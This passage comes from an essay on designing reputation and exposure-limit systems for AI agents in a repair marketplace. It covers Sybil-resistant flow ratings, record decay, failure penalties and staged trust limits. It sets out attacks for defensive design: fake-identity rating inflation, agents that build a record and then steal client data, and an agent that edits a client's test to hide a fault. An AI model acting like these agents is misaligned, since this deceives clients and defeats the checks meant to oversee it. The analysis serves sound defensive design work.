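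Maximum flow passes both tests, but *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that it still allows very profitable attacks. In the example above, X has a rating of $70. If the farmer attaches 99 identities to X, each also gets a rating of $70. None scores higher than X, but a client that trusts all 100 identities separately could lose $7,000.

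The study therefore compares the total reputation of the attacker's identities with what the attacker has earned through real work. An attack is "strongly beneficial" if it costs nothing or if the ratio of gain to cost grows without limit as the attacker adds identities. The attacker can add them side by side, as in the example, or in a chain where each one vouches for the next.

Stannat and colleagues prove that a reputation system resists these attacks if it meets all of these conditions. An agent must have no reputation unless a chain of dealings connects it to the client. Identities added side by side must share what one would have received alone, and the scores along an endless chain must add up to a finite total. Trust passed through intermediaries must not exceed what the weakest link allows, and extra routes must not add more trust together than they would separately.

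Some of this protection comes at the expense of honest agents. If a trusted repairer recommends ten good colleagues, the side-by-side rule makes them share the credit that one colleague would have received. The protection is also limited, as Stannat and colleagues acknowledge, because it only keeps the ratio of an attacker's gain to its contribution finite. An attacker could still gain ten times what it contributed, however many identities it used.

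### Anduin: ratings from payment records

Ramji and colleagues tested whether x402 payment records alone could provide ratings that are expensive to forge. Their system, Anduin, traces routes from a buyer to a provider it already uses, then to another customer of that provider, and finally to a provider the buyer is considering, which that customer has also paid. The amounts paid set the capacity of each link.

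In the paper's example, the buyer has paid its known provider $4. One other customer has paid $8 to the known provider and $8 to the candidate, and another has paid $1 to each. Anduin can rate the candidate in three ways:

- *Maximum flow* gives 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4 link.
- *Summation* lets each customer use the buyer's $4 separately. The first contributes 4 and the second contributes 1, for a rating of 5.
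- *Amplified flow* pools these separate allowances. The two customers bring the available capacity to $8, and the first can use all of it, so the rating is 8.

The less strict versions exist because maximum flow produces too many ties. A candidate's rating can't exceed what the buyer has spent with providers it already knows, and for 78% of the buyers in the study, several candidates had the same rating.

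Ramji and colleagues prove that, for all three ratings, an attacker who pays *m* dollars to outsiders can't give its own provider a rating above *m*. Every false route must pass through a fake customer, whose influence depends on how much it has paid a provider the buyer knows. That money leaves the attacker's control. Dividing it among a thousand fake customers doesn't increase the total, and payments between the attacker's own wallets can't raise the rating above *m*.

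The researchers measured accuracy by using 90 days of payments to predict the first new provider each buyer would pay in the following 30 days. Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers paid an eligible new provider in that time. These buyers had an average of 381 candidates each, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time. The researchers also calculated the cheapest way to place a fake provider at or near the top of all 813 buyers' lists.

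| How the system ranks candidates | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of reaching the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Amount spent by fellow customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

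Amplified flow was almost as accurate as counting fellow customers, and it made taking first place 23 times as expensive for an attacker. The price was $8,259, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. Counting all of a provider's buyers made first place even harder to take, but only because the leader had so many buyers that overtaking it would require 12.8 million fake payments. Under that method, a place in the top ten cost $848.

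The figures for the three flow ratings are based on the dollar value of each payment plus the network fee. Amplified flow reached 23.6% accuracy when the researchers used the logarithm of spending instead, which reduces the influence of very large payments. They didn't calculate what it would cost to attack that version, so the 23.6% accuracy and the 20% attack cost are for different versions.

The total also doesn't show how exposed one buyer was. That buyer accounted for $12,612 of the $41,331 spent, yet under amplified flow, taking first place on its list cost only $291, or 2.3% of its spending. An attacker that could divert more than that share to a worthless service would profit. Counting fellow customers was still far worse, since first place then cost only $1.86.

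Accuracy rose to 25.5% when the researchers counted the different days on which a buyer had paid a provider. An agent can make hundreds of payments in seconds, so coming back on another day is better evidence that it was satisfied. Ramji and colleagues did not estimate the cost of attacking this version, because an attacker would have to spend time as well as money. But by their definitions, under summation or amplified flow, a thousand fake customers could each pay once on the same day and together add a thousand units to a rating. Counting days may therefore offer little protection against attack, and a designer should estimate that cost before adopting this version.

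### Where Anduin's guarantee stops

The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't control any provider the buyer already uses. Suppose the farmer sells the buyer an honest weather forecast for one cent. The farmer's fake customers can then buy forecasts too, and the farmer gets each cent back. Under summation or amplified flow, each fake customer adds another cent to the rating of the farmer's repair agent and costs the farmer only network fees. Strict maximum flow is less accurate, but it gives some protection here because it would limit the total through the forecast service to one cent.

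The proof also treats a payment to an outsider as a complete loss, but the attacker receives a service in return and may be able to use or resell it. The limit applies to each forged rating separately. Once the farmer has paid the known providers, the same fake customers can give equally high ratings to ten of its agents for little more than additional fees, so taking the first ten places may cost hardly more than taking the first.

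Anduin's accuracy figures measure how well it predicts a buyer's next purchase, not whether the service was any good. A popular provider that does poor work could still be the correct prediction. Circle, which employed the researchers, issues USDC and sells payment infrastructure for agents, so it has an interest in showing that payment records can support a reputation system. Other researchers could check the result because the payments are on public ledgers.

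In the repair market, suppose a client asks Anduin for summation ratings of the two agents that have each completed forty $20 jobs. The farmer's false clients have paid only the farmer, so its agent gets zero. To raise that to $800, the farmer would have to spend $800 with repairers the client already uses. The honest newcomer needn't spend anything, but its forty clients count only if they have also hired repairers this client uses. If half of them have each spent at least $20 with such a repairer, and this client has too, the newcomer's rating is $400. The farmer can beat that for just over $400, a small investment if it expects to steal customer data worth $10,000.

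### AgentValve: a shared limit on payments

A rating helps a client choose an agent, but it doesn't limit how much clients can lose to a farmer in total. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes using flow to decide whether a payment may go ahead. The system starts with a few honest parties, called TrustRoots, which extend limited amounts of trust to others. A buyer that wants to pay $50 needs routes to the seller with at least $50 of unused capacity.

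The system reserves that capacity when it makes the payment. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases the capacity and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by $50. A neutral report releases the capacity without adding any, and a complaint removes it permanently.

Reserving capacity prevents the attack that Stannat and colleagues found in maximum flow. In AgentValve's example, honest agents have two links, each with a capacity of 10, to a farmer's group of identities. They can lose at most 20 to the whole group at any moment, because a payment to one identity uses up capacity the others would need. This limit didn't change in tests with up to 10,000 false identities. Under systems that simply added up good reports, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities.

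A malicious buyer could make false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by requiring the buyer to have paid honest agents first and capping the number of links in each route. With a cap of six links, each dollar the attacker has paid to honest agents lets it destroy at most $5 of capacity between them. A refund could make the attack cheaper, because it returns the money without removing the trust that the payment created.

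AgentValve limits only what honest agents can lose at one time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system treats the buyer's silence as a neutral report and releases the capacity. The farmer could then steal the same $20 again. An imitator can also raise the limit by doing good work, since each satisfied buyer extends more trust to it.

Strict limits can block honest business too. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from about six months of Ethereum payments, with 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. Of 100 sampled payment requests, 44 were impossible by any route, and the most generous route limits they tested allowed only 50. In simulated networks with more links, nearly all payments could go ahead. Authorising a common type of payment cost $0.04 to $0.21, which is reasonable for a $20 repair but many times the price of a one-cent forecast.

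### Doing without a global score

When ratings start from each client, an agent has no single public reputation. One client may rate it at $400 and another at zero because they have hired different repairers. The agent can't advertise its score, and a marketplace can't easily set a rule such as "a rating of $500 qualifies an agent for this job". The agent also has a harder time challenging a bad rating, because the rating depends on somebody else's payment history.

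Clients with no payment history get no ratings, and new agents remain unrated until a connected client hires them. Outsiders may be unable to use the excellent record of an honest agent that serves a separate community, such as firms in one country. Personal ratings also make cheating harder to punish, because a cheated client's warning may not count for clients that have no connection to it. The agent can then move to another part of the network and continue cheating.

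Personal ratings also depend on payment histories that companies may not want competitors to see. A marketplace could keep the payments private and calculate the ratings itself, but clients would then have to trust its calculations.

All clients can still see the same score if every calculation starts from the same trusted parties, as in EigenTrust. But whoever chooses those parties has great influence over who gets work, and a reputation farmer has a strong reason to corrupt them.

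The repair market already checks its principals and audits some of their jobs, so it can offer a common score without relying on unknown raters. It should count verified successes and failures, limit the influence of each client's principal, and publish the number of independent clients behind each estimate. Personal ratings would be most useful as a second check on agents whose clients the marketplace can't identify. On an open network where nobody checks identities, they may be the only ratings worth using.

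## Updating the record over time and after failures

A score that simply counts verified successes and failures gives a repair from last year the same weight as one from this morning. That makes sense only if the agent hasn't changed. A marketplace can discount old results when a principal declares a new model, but agents also change in ways nobody declares. For example, a provider may adjust a rented model, the agent's memory may fill up with notes, or clients may move to software the agent has never seen.

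Old acts should also count for less over time, because a long record weakens the motive to behave well. After 1,000 good repairs, one bad one barely changes the average, so the principal loses little by cutting corners.

### How long a record remembers

The usual method is exponential decay. Whenever an agent completes a job, the marketplace multiplies the weight of every earlier act by a factor *d*, slightly below 1, and gives the new act a weight of 1. The score is the weight of the successes divided by the weight of all acts. In a long record, the weights add up to about 1/(1 − *d*), which is the effective number of acts counted. With *d* = 0.98, that number is about 50, so one new success can raise the score by at most 2 percentage points.

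| *d* | Effective memory | Largest share from one new success | An act counts half after | Highest success rate the Beta model can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 acts | 10% | 7 acts | 91.7% |
| 0.98 | 50 acts | 2% | 34 acts | 98.1% |
| 0.995 | 200 acts | 0.5% | 138 acts | 99.5% |

A short memory reveals a decline sooner, but the last column, which assumes a flat start, shows that even a flawless agent can then prove little. The marketplace can choose *d* by testing several values on past records and using the one that best predicts the next job. It should also keep the faded entries, so that a client with a $20,000 job can look further back.

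If old evidence loses weight only with each new job, an idle agent can keep its score for years. The alternative is for evidence to lose weight as time passes. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, shrinks the success and failure counts in equal proportion, so an idle agent's average stays the same but rests on less and less evidence. Cairn, the rating platform that Chard and colleagues built, instead pulls an idle agent's score back towards 0.5, and evidence loses half its weight every three days.

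A half-life of three days may suit a web service that can break overnight. But a repair agent that does forty jobs a month would never have more than about six jobs' worth of evidence, and its Cairn score would stay around 0.75 even if it never failed. A half-life of about 26 days would raise that limit to 50 jobs' worth.

### Why a settled reputation stops motivating

The economist Bengt Holmström explained in 1999 how career concerns can motivate workers who aren't paid by results. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) sets out a two-period version. A worker's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. They then offer a wage equal to their estimate of the worker's talent, so the worker works hard to look talented. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, but the worker still can't slack, because low output would look like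 a lack of talent.

The strength of this motive depends on how much one result changes the employers' estimate. If talent varies as much between workers as luck does between results, employers shift their estimate by half of any surprise in the first result, but by only 1/51 of any surprise in the fiftieth. If talent keeps changing, old results become less relevant and new ones continue to matter. Exponential decay has a similar effect because it keeps the newest act's share from falling below 2%.

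Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that some reputations eventually disappear. In their model, a seller deals with one customer after another, and each customer sees only imperfect signs of how earlier ones fared. The seller is either committed to good conduct or behaves well only when doing so is profitable.

At first, an opportunistic seller gains by imitating a committed one. Once customers are almost sure it is committed, a lapse barely hurts its reputation. With the failure rates used earlier for careful and careless agents, one failure cuts a client's confidence from 50% to 9.1%, but only from 99.9% to 99.0%. The seller therefore begins to cut corners, and over time its many small lapses reveal that it is opportunistic.

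This result concerns the long run, and a marketplace might close before reaching it. It also depends on customers being unable to tell a lapse from bad luck, so audits of conduct help. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a lasting reputation needs a continuing source of doubt about the seller, such as the possibility that the seller's type changes. Model updates are such a source for AI agents.

A cruder remedy is to delete everything except the latest acts. In *Limited Records and Reputation*, Liu and Skrzypacz studied a seller whose customers see only its last *K* actions. They found that an opportunist can behave well until its last betrayal drops out of view, exploit a customer who sees a clean record, and start again. If an AI agent's record covered only its last 50 jobs, an opportunist would know that it could cheat again after 50 honest ones. Exponential decay avoids this sudden reset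 by reducing the weight of old acts gradually, though requiring a fixed score for better jobs can bring it back.

### Ratings that inform and ratings that motivate

*Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2021) shows that publishing everything a marketplace knows may not encourage the most effort. In the career-concerns model, the rating that produces the most effort is a weighted sum of past observations, like a fading score, but a single rate of fading does not produce it. A single-rate score is a Markov process, which means that its next value depends only on its present value and the latest act. The best rating is the sum of two such processes. It combines evidence of different kinds and ages, and greater effort can lower some of the worker's later ratings.

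Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2025) model company ratings in *Motivational and informational financial ratings*. A rating can draw on evidence of the manager's effort and of the company's underlying quality. Investors would ignore a rating based only on effort, because they have already guessed the effort and want to know about the company. The manager couldn't improve a rating based only on the company's quality. In this model, a mixture of the two motivates the manager best, and the most informative rating produces the least effort.

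Something similar could happen in the repair market. If clients can see a precise test score for an agent's model, they may give less weight to how its principal's jobs turned out, leaving the principal with less reason to pay for careful testing.

Yildirim finds that full disclosure is best with one worker and two periods, but generally not when several workers have related talent and each employer sees only its own worker's rating. In that case, a colleague's good results make a worker look talented too, so the worker can rely on them and do less. The same can happen when principals share one record for agents that run the same model.

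The best way to report results also depends on the kind of work. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) separates work in which effort makes results more consistent, such as maintenance, from work in which effort makes them riskier, such as innovation. For maintenance, the rating that encourages the most effort shows poor results in full and groups the good ones together. For innovation, it groups the poor results so that people are willing to take risks. Most software repair resembles maintenance, so the marketplace could show every failure in detail but put all scores above 0.95 in one band.

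### What one failure costs

A failure is stronger evidence than a success, and under the earlier assumptions it takes about 24 successes to offset one failure. Suppose the marketplace builds that weight into a score with *d* = 0.98, and an agent with a perfect record fails. The total weight of its successes falls from 50 to 49, the failure adds a weight of 24, and the score drops from 1 to 49/73, or about 0.67.

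After *n* clean jobs, with *q* = 0.98 to the power *n*, the score is:

(50 − *q*) / (50 + 23*q*)

The agent needs about 110 clean jobs to get back to 0.95, which takes nearly three months at forty jobs a month. Without fading, an agent that failed after 50 successes would need about 406 clean jobs.

A threshold of 0.95 would be too strict for these weights, because an agent would need 110 clean jobs in a row after a failure to reach it. A careful agent, which succeeds at 99% of its jobs, has only a 33% chance of doing that, so it would spend at least two thirds of its time below the threshold. A threshold of 0.80 requires 33 clean jobs after a failure. Careful agents could then qualify up to 72% of the time, and careless ones no more than about 3%.

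The weighted score of 0.67 is also easy to mistake for a success rate. The Beta model, which counts the failure once, gives an expected success rate of about 96%. Clients should see that estimate, while the marketplace uses the weighted score to decide which jobs the agent may take.

### Error, negligence and deceit

Requiring an agent to do 110 clean jobs to make up for an honest error is unfair and makes poor use of the evidence. The weight of 24 applies when nobody knows why the job failed, and an investigation can change it a great deal.

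Suppose careful agents fail through an unforeseeable error on 0.8% of jobs and through negligence, such as skipping a required test, on 0.2%. For careless agents the figures are 1% and 9%. These add up to the failure rates of 1% and 10% used before. An unforeseeable error is almost as common among careful agents as among careless ones, so one such error cancels the evidence from only about two successes. Negligence is 45 times as common among careless agents, so one instance cancels the evidence from about 40.

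| Finding | Weight in successes | Score after the failure | Clean jobs needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 2 | 0.96 | None |
| Cause unknown | 24 | 0.67 | 110 |
| Negligence | 40 | 0.55 | 135 |

The designer has to estimate these rates from audited failures. The marketplace should base the weight on the logs rather than the principal's explanation, since every principal would claim an honest error. An agent that promptly reports its own mistake makes the investigation easier, and weighting self-reported errors less would give principals a reason to allow such reports.

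Deceit needs separate treatment. If an agent edits a client's test to hide a fault, later repairs do little to restore trust in its honesty, because a dishonest agent imitating an honest one would make them too. Clean jobs should not erase the offence either. Otherwise, an agent that stole data worth $10,000 could return to a score of 0.95 by completing 110 jobs at $20 each, or $2,200 of work. A finding of deceit therefore belongs on the principal's record, where only time, repayment to the client and audits of later conduct can reduce its effect.

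### Appeals

An agent also needs a way to challenge a wrong finding. With the test error rates used earlier, about three quarters of a careful agent's failed tests would be errors, compared with a fifth of a careless agent's. Routinely rechecking failed repairs would remove most of these errors before anyone had to complain.

For the remaining disputes, the marketplace could set a deadline for appeals and choose a reviewer who had no part in the first decision. During the review, it could mark the entry as disputed and limit the agent to small jobs, then recalculate the score if the reviewer overturns the finding. A fee that is refunded when an appeal succeeds would discourage principals from contesting every finding, though it has to be small enough for a two-person firm to afford.

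Clients shouldn't be able to erase a failure on their own. A principal that expects to lose $1,000 of work while its record recovers would gladly pay a client $200 to withdraw a complaint about a $20 job. Future clients can't learn much from a clean record if they can't see how many entries were removed. The marketplace should keep the original finding, the appeal and the reason for any change.

### Permanent marks or forgiveness

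A permanent mark on an agent's record deters misconduct and warns every later client, which is valuable if dishonest agents stay dishonest. But if the mark remains after the fault is gone, it can keep a good agent out of work.

*Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) shows how permanent records can close a market. In the model, sellers switch between good and bad over time, and the average seller isn't worth buying from. One bad review lowers buyers' confidence in a seller to below the average. As the review ages, their confidence rises back towards the average but never above it, so nobody buys from that seller again or discovers that it has improved. Eventually every seller has a bad review and trade stops.

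Deleting bad reviews after a suitable time prevents this. If a fraction *μ* of sellers is good and types reset at rate *φ*, then a time *t* after a bad review the chance that the seller is good is:

*μ*(1 − e^(−*φt*))

If half of all sellers are good and each seller has one reset a year on average, the probability that a seller who got a bad review is now good is 32% after one year and 40% after about 1.6 years. A marketplace that wanted 40% confidence before giving a seller another chance would delete the bad review after about 1.6 years.

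Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo conclude that a market where the average seller isn't worth hiring should keep bad reviews for a long time and good ones only briefly. Visible praise separates good sellers from those with blank records, which makes the latter look worse. If buyers then avoid every seller without a record, nobody new gets a chance. Taken to its limit, this policy would leave agents unable to earn anything by good conduct. But the repair market's newcomers succeed at 94.5% of their early jobs, so the policy may not apply there. Where average quality is high, the same model allows many other policies.

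Elul and Gottardi, whom Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo cite, argue almost the reverse for credit markets, that lenders should forget defaults and remember repayments forever. The disagreement is partly about the record's purpose. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo mainly want buyers to keep discovering which sellers are good, while the reputation models they contrast with their own are about how a record affects effort.

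Evidence from eBay suggests that a damaged reputation affects how sellers behave. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that when a seller received its first negative feedback, its weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8%. Further negative feedback arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave, and they received more negative feedback than usual just before they did. Some may have been getting worse at the work, but the pattern also fits sellers who stopped trying once they had less reputation to protect.

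An agent can abandon a damaged record more easily than a person can. Gatta and colleagues treat rebuilding the record and returning under a new name as alternatives, and a principal will choose the easier one. If forty good reports qualify a newcomer for better jobs but an agent with one failure needs 110, even an honest principal has a reason to start again under a new name. Recovery from an honest error should therefore take no longer than a fresh start. After deceit, faster recovery would reward the offence, so the marketplace has to rely on knowing who the principal is.

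### Cairn's simulations

Under Cairn's formula, an agent's score recovers from bad ratings within days. One entirely bad rating lowers a new agent's score from 0.500 to 0.458, and ten at once lower it to about 0.18. After twelve days without new ratings, the score is back at 0.48, almost the same as a newcomer's.

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring method on simulated agents that hire and rate one another, and averaged the results over 100 runs. When unreliable agents gave truthful ratings, the final scores differed from the agents' true accuracy by only 0.017 on average. The method detected colluders, who praised one another and gave everyone else zero, while they were a minority, but detection collapsed once they made up half the population or more. As slanderers approached half of the population, the method wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents.

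Honest reviewers may not be the majority where identities are easy to create. Xiong and colleagues flagged about nine in ten reviewers on Base as Sybil identities.

The detection of liars also depended on how agents chose their partners. The researchers measured it with an F1 score, which combines missed liars and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with higher reputation scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents refused to deal with anyone below a fixed standard, because suspected liars got no more work and so produced no more evidence. A marketplace that excludes low-scoring agents should therefore still give some of them small, audited jobs, because honest agents need the work to recover and dishonest ones may be exposed by it.

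Agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad were harder to keep out. After the method caught them, they got little work, their bad ratings faded, and other agents rehired them before the method caught them again. That may be tolerable if the agent only gives a wrong weather forecast, but if it steals customer data, another client is harmed each time it is rehired.

Warnings also have to reach the people who need them. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's real records by describing a task, then checked whether the first five results included the tool or data source an agent had used for it. The results included it 65% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time for tools and sources with mostly negative ratings, compared with 72% for the rest. Finding no warning in a search is therefore weak evidence that a tool or source is safe.

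### When nearly every rating is good

All of these methods depend on clients reporting failures. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that ratings on an online labour market rose over time and became less useful. They argue that clients feel pressure to leave above-average ratings because they don't want to harm the worker, and each generous rating raises the average that the next has to match. The harm that makes bad ratings a deterrent also makes clients reluctant to give them.

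A heavy penalty for failure could make this worse. A client who knows that one bad report on a $20 repair will set the agent back three months may call the job a success. The marketplace can reduce this pressure somewhat by asking clients only for facts about the repair and deciding for itself how much the answers count.

Rating inflation also makes a fixed threshold easier to meet. If a typical rating rises from 85 to 95, a requirement of 90 that once selected the better agents now admits nearly all of them. Fading older ratings doesn't correct this, because the newest ratings are the most inflated.

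Ranking agents against one another would restore the differences, but employers disagree about whether such rankings are wise. Yildirim notes that Adobe, Microsoft and General Electric had moved away from them by the mid-2010s, partly to avoid penalising talented people in strong groups, while Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened theirs since 2022. In a marketplace full of good repair agents, even the lowest-ranked tenth might be good enough to hire.

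A written scale avoids that problem by defining each score. Cairn's runs from 1.0 for a flawless interaction to 0.0 for a harmful one. Chard and colleagues had a language model use it to rate three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The average score was above 0.65 for 73% of the agents and below 0.35 for 10%, so the scale did distinguish between agents. The scores barely correlated with karma, the site's measure of popularity. A second model largely agreed with the first, and most of their disagreements were in the middle of the scale. Their agreement doesn't prove that either model was right. Scoring comments is also easier than judging a repair.

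Manipulation can also inflate scores, but less evenly than generosity does. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found that suspected Sybil feedback had raised scores most for agents that offered an actual service, the ones clients are most likely to choose. Lowering every score by the same amount would preserve those agents' unfair lead.

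## Limiting what a good record allows an agent to do

After forty clean repairs, the chance that the honest newcomer's agent is careful is 97.8%, which is nearly all a client with another $20 date fault needs to know. But an imitator would have done the same forty repairs just as well, so the record shows the agent's skill but not what it would do with a job worth stealing from. One good act can be strong evidence about an agent but justify trusting it with only a few dollars more.

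The agent's *exposure limit*, the most that others can lose through it at its present standing, has to stay small. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a reputation as a valuable asset that its owner can put up as collateral for cooperative behaviour. A pawnbroker won't lend $20,000 against a $200 watch, however honest the customer seems. Likewise, a marketplace should estimate how much an agent's reputation is worth to its principal before deciding how much to entrust to the agent.

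### The gain from one betrayal

Gatta and colleagues describe an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The *level* is how good the agent's ratings are, and the *maturity* is how much recent evidence supports them. Together they determine the volume *v*, the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent in one period. An agent gets no business if it has a perfect rating but no history, or a long history of bad ratings.

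In each period the agent chooses between honest work and betrayal. If it works honestly, it earns a fee that is a share of the volume, and it decides how much effort to spend on quality. If it betrays its clients, it takes a larger share of the volume, forfeits any stake, pays a fixed cost to restart and continues from a worse position. Looking at one period alone, betrayal pays better than honest work when:

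(share stealable − fee − stake × (1 − cost of capital)) × *v* > restart cost

The stake here is a share of the volume, and the cost of capital is what an honest agent loses each period on every dollar it ties up.

Suppose a thief could take 80% of the volume, the honest fee is 5%, restarting costs $200 and the market requires no stake. Each dollar of volume then adds 75 cents to the advantage of stealing over honest work, so stealing is more profitable once the volume exceeds about $267. If the market requires a stake of half the volume, and capital costs 2% of the stake, each dollar adds only 26 cents and the threshold rises to about $769. A stake of about 77% of the volume would remove the advantage at any volume.

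This benchmark leaves out several things. A thief also saves the cost of doing the job well, and if that cost is $20, the first threshold falls from $267 to $240. The formula holds only if the thief always forfeits the stake, but some betrayals go unproved. Most importantly, it leaves out future business, and an agent that would lose years of good business by stealing may stay honest well above the threshold.

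### Why a better reputation can increase the temptation

A better reputation gives an agent more future income to lose, but it also brings in more business to steal from. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much the agent values later income. Gatta and colleagues solve exactly the limiting case in which reputations hardly change, so an agent that restarts stays small. In that case, an agent without a stake is more tempted to steal as its reputation grows if the share of its business it can steal exceeds the present value of the honest fees on the same business.

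If an agent values a dollar of next period's income at 90 cents today, a fee of 5 cents in every period is worth 50 cents in total. Stealing 80 cents is worth more, so each extra dollar of business makes betrayal more attractive. If the agent values next period's dollar at 95 cents, the fees are worth a full dollar, and more business gives it more reason to be honest.

The table applies the model to the numbers above, assuming that a restarted agent attracts only $20 of business per period:

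| What the agent considers | Stake | Volume above which betrayal pays |
|---|---|---|
| This period only | None | $267 |
| This period only | Half the volume | $769 |
| The future, with next period's dollar worth 90 cents | None | $637 |
| The future, with next period's dollar worth 90 cents | Half the volume | Never |
| The future, with next period's dollar worth 95 cents | None | Never |

In the model, an agent is more patient when clients arrive more often, because its next fee comes sooner. A busy agent therefore has more reason to stay honest than an agent with an equally good record that gets two jobs a year. The table also overstates how much reputation deters cheating, because an agent that could restart and quickly rebuild its business would lose less.

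Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer to test how far these results extend. The exact formula accurately located the boundary between honesty and betrayal when each period moved the reputation only a thousandth of the way from the old evidence to the new. As records updated faster, the true boundary moved away from the formula's prediction, and temptation no longer rose or fell consistently with reputation. A marketplace whose scores react quickly should therefore calculate the boundary for its own conditions.

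In these calculations, larger stakes and greater patience generally reduced the range of reputations at which an agent gained from betrayal. So did making a cheat start again with nothing instead of letting it keep part of its record. The repair market should therefore cut an agent's limit to zero after proven deceit, since taking a few points off its score would leave it with much of what it had earned.

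Larger stakes, however, gave honest agents less reason to put effort into their work, because the cost of capital reduced their profit from additional business. Effort also fell as ratings improved, though it rose as the record matured. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a market should require the smallest stake that prevents betrayal. These results come from a theoretical model with chosen numbers, and nobody has yet fitted it to the behaviour of real agents.

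### Setting the limit below what the agent would forfeit

A designer can turn the model into a rule that needs only rough estimates:

gain from betrayal < chance of proof × (lost profit + restart cost + stake)

Lost profit is the profit the principal gives up while a new identity builds a record as good as the old one's. Suppose half of all betrayals in the repair market are proved, new names are almost free, nobody has posted a stake, and a thief can take everything clients entrust to it. The profits and waiting times below are invented.

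| Standing | Monthly profit | Months before the next step | Profit lost by starting again | Highest safe limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | $200 | 1 | $0 | $0 |
| First step | $500 | 2 | $300 | $150 |
| Second step | $900 | 3 | $1,500 | $750 |
| Third step | $1,600 | n/a | $5,700 | $2,850 |

If a principal at the second step had to start again, it would earn $200 instead of $900 for one month, then $500 instead of $900 for two more, losing $1,500 in total. It should therefore be able to steal at most half of that, $750. Under this rule, a new agent should not be able to steal anything, because it has no standing to lose. Its first jobs have to be backed by a stake, or limited to losses small enough for somebody to bear.

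After a month of forty $20 repairs, the newcomer's agent qualifies for a limit of $150. If it does forty jobs in the two months before the second step, and the marketplace spreads the rise from $150 to $750 evenly over them, each sound repair raises the limit by $15. Under these assumptions, that is the second answer to how much one good act should count.

The limit has to cover all of the principal's agents and every job that a client could still complain about. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes a scheme called reputation lag, in which a seller cheats many buyers before the first complaint reaches its score. An agent that does a $500 job every day, for clients who need ten days to notice a theft, could steal $5,000 before the first client notices. AgentValve applies the same principle by tying up trust until each payment is settled.

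The marketplace should also recalculate the limit when an agent's business falls. An agent that has lost half its clients to a cheaper competitor may still have a perfect record, but its principal has less to lose.

The rule compares the limit with what a thief would *gain*, which may differ greatly from what the client would lose. Stolen customer data might sell for $10,000 but cost the client $100,000 in lawsuits. Deleting a database might also cost the client $100,000, even though the agent earns nothing from it. The forfeiture has to exceed the gain to deter theft, but only a limit on the loss protects clients from mistakes and malice. A careful designer calculates both limits and uses the stricter one.

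### Raising the limit in steps

Before each step, the agent should have a record of verified work at similar stakes. Otherwise, it could act like a seller who is honest in small sales and then cheats in a large one, a problem researchers call value imbalance. *ReputationPro* (2013) mentions a Californian who cheated victims out of more than $300,000 in total. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly warns that AI agents could inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

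Work at similar stakes is informative because agents that would steal that amount have a chance to do so. It doesn't expose an agent that is waiting for $20,000, so the size of each increase in the limit matters. Almost any dishonest agent will wait for a tenfold increase, but it gains little by waiting for an increase of a fifth and may as well steal now, while the damage is small.

Small steps make honest agents wait too. A $150 limit that grows tenfold every three months passes $20,000 after nine months, while one that doubles every three months takes two years. The steps in the table are fairly steep, since an imitator at the second step can gain another $2,100 by behaving well for three months. They rely on the principal wanting to stay in business, so a designer who doubts this should use smaller steps.

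No single act, however impressive, should raise the limit by much. If returning a $5,000 overpayment raised an agent's limit by $8,000, an imitator could return the money, later steal the extra $8,000, and end up with a $3,000 profit. The increase therefore has to be smaller than what the act cost the agent, and in practice far smaller, since the principal may have staged the overpayment. The marketplace could record the act as evidence of honesty but raise the limit no more than it would for an ordinary job at that step.

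Clients can also make large jobs less risky instead of waiting for an agent with a high limit. A client could divide a $20,000 repair into twenty stages of $1,000, pay for each one after checking it, and have the agent work on a copy of the payment system that uses invented customers. The client's own engineer would then install the result. The honest newcomer could do such a job with a limit near $1,000 if its record showed the necessary skill.

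An agent also needs separate limits for each skill. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) sets trust separately for each of an agent's skills. A sales agent may assess potential customers freely but only draft contracts, not carry them out. At the levels between these two, a person approves each action or checks a sample. The design doesn't specify how good results should move a skill from one level to the next. In the repair market, the principal's total limit could depend on what it would forfeit, with a lower limit for each kind of work its agent has rarely done.

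Some actions should stay outside the reputation scheme. *The Agentic Company OS* keeps legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions under control whatever the agent's record elsewhere. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that agents in high-stakes fields get access only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. A repair agent with a thousand clean jobs should still need the client's permission to delete customer records or release customers' money, because forfeiting income or a stake would not undo the act.

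### Score thresholds and gradual limits

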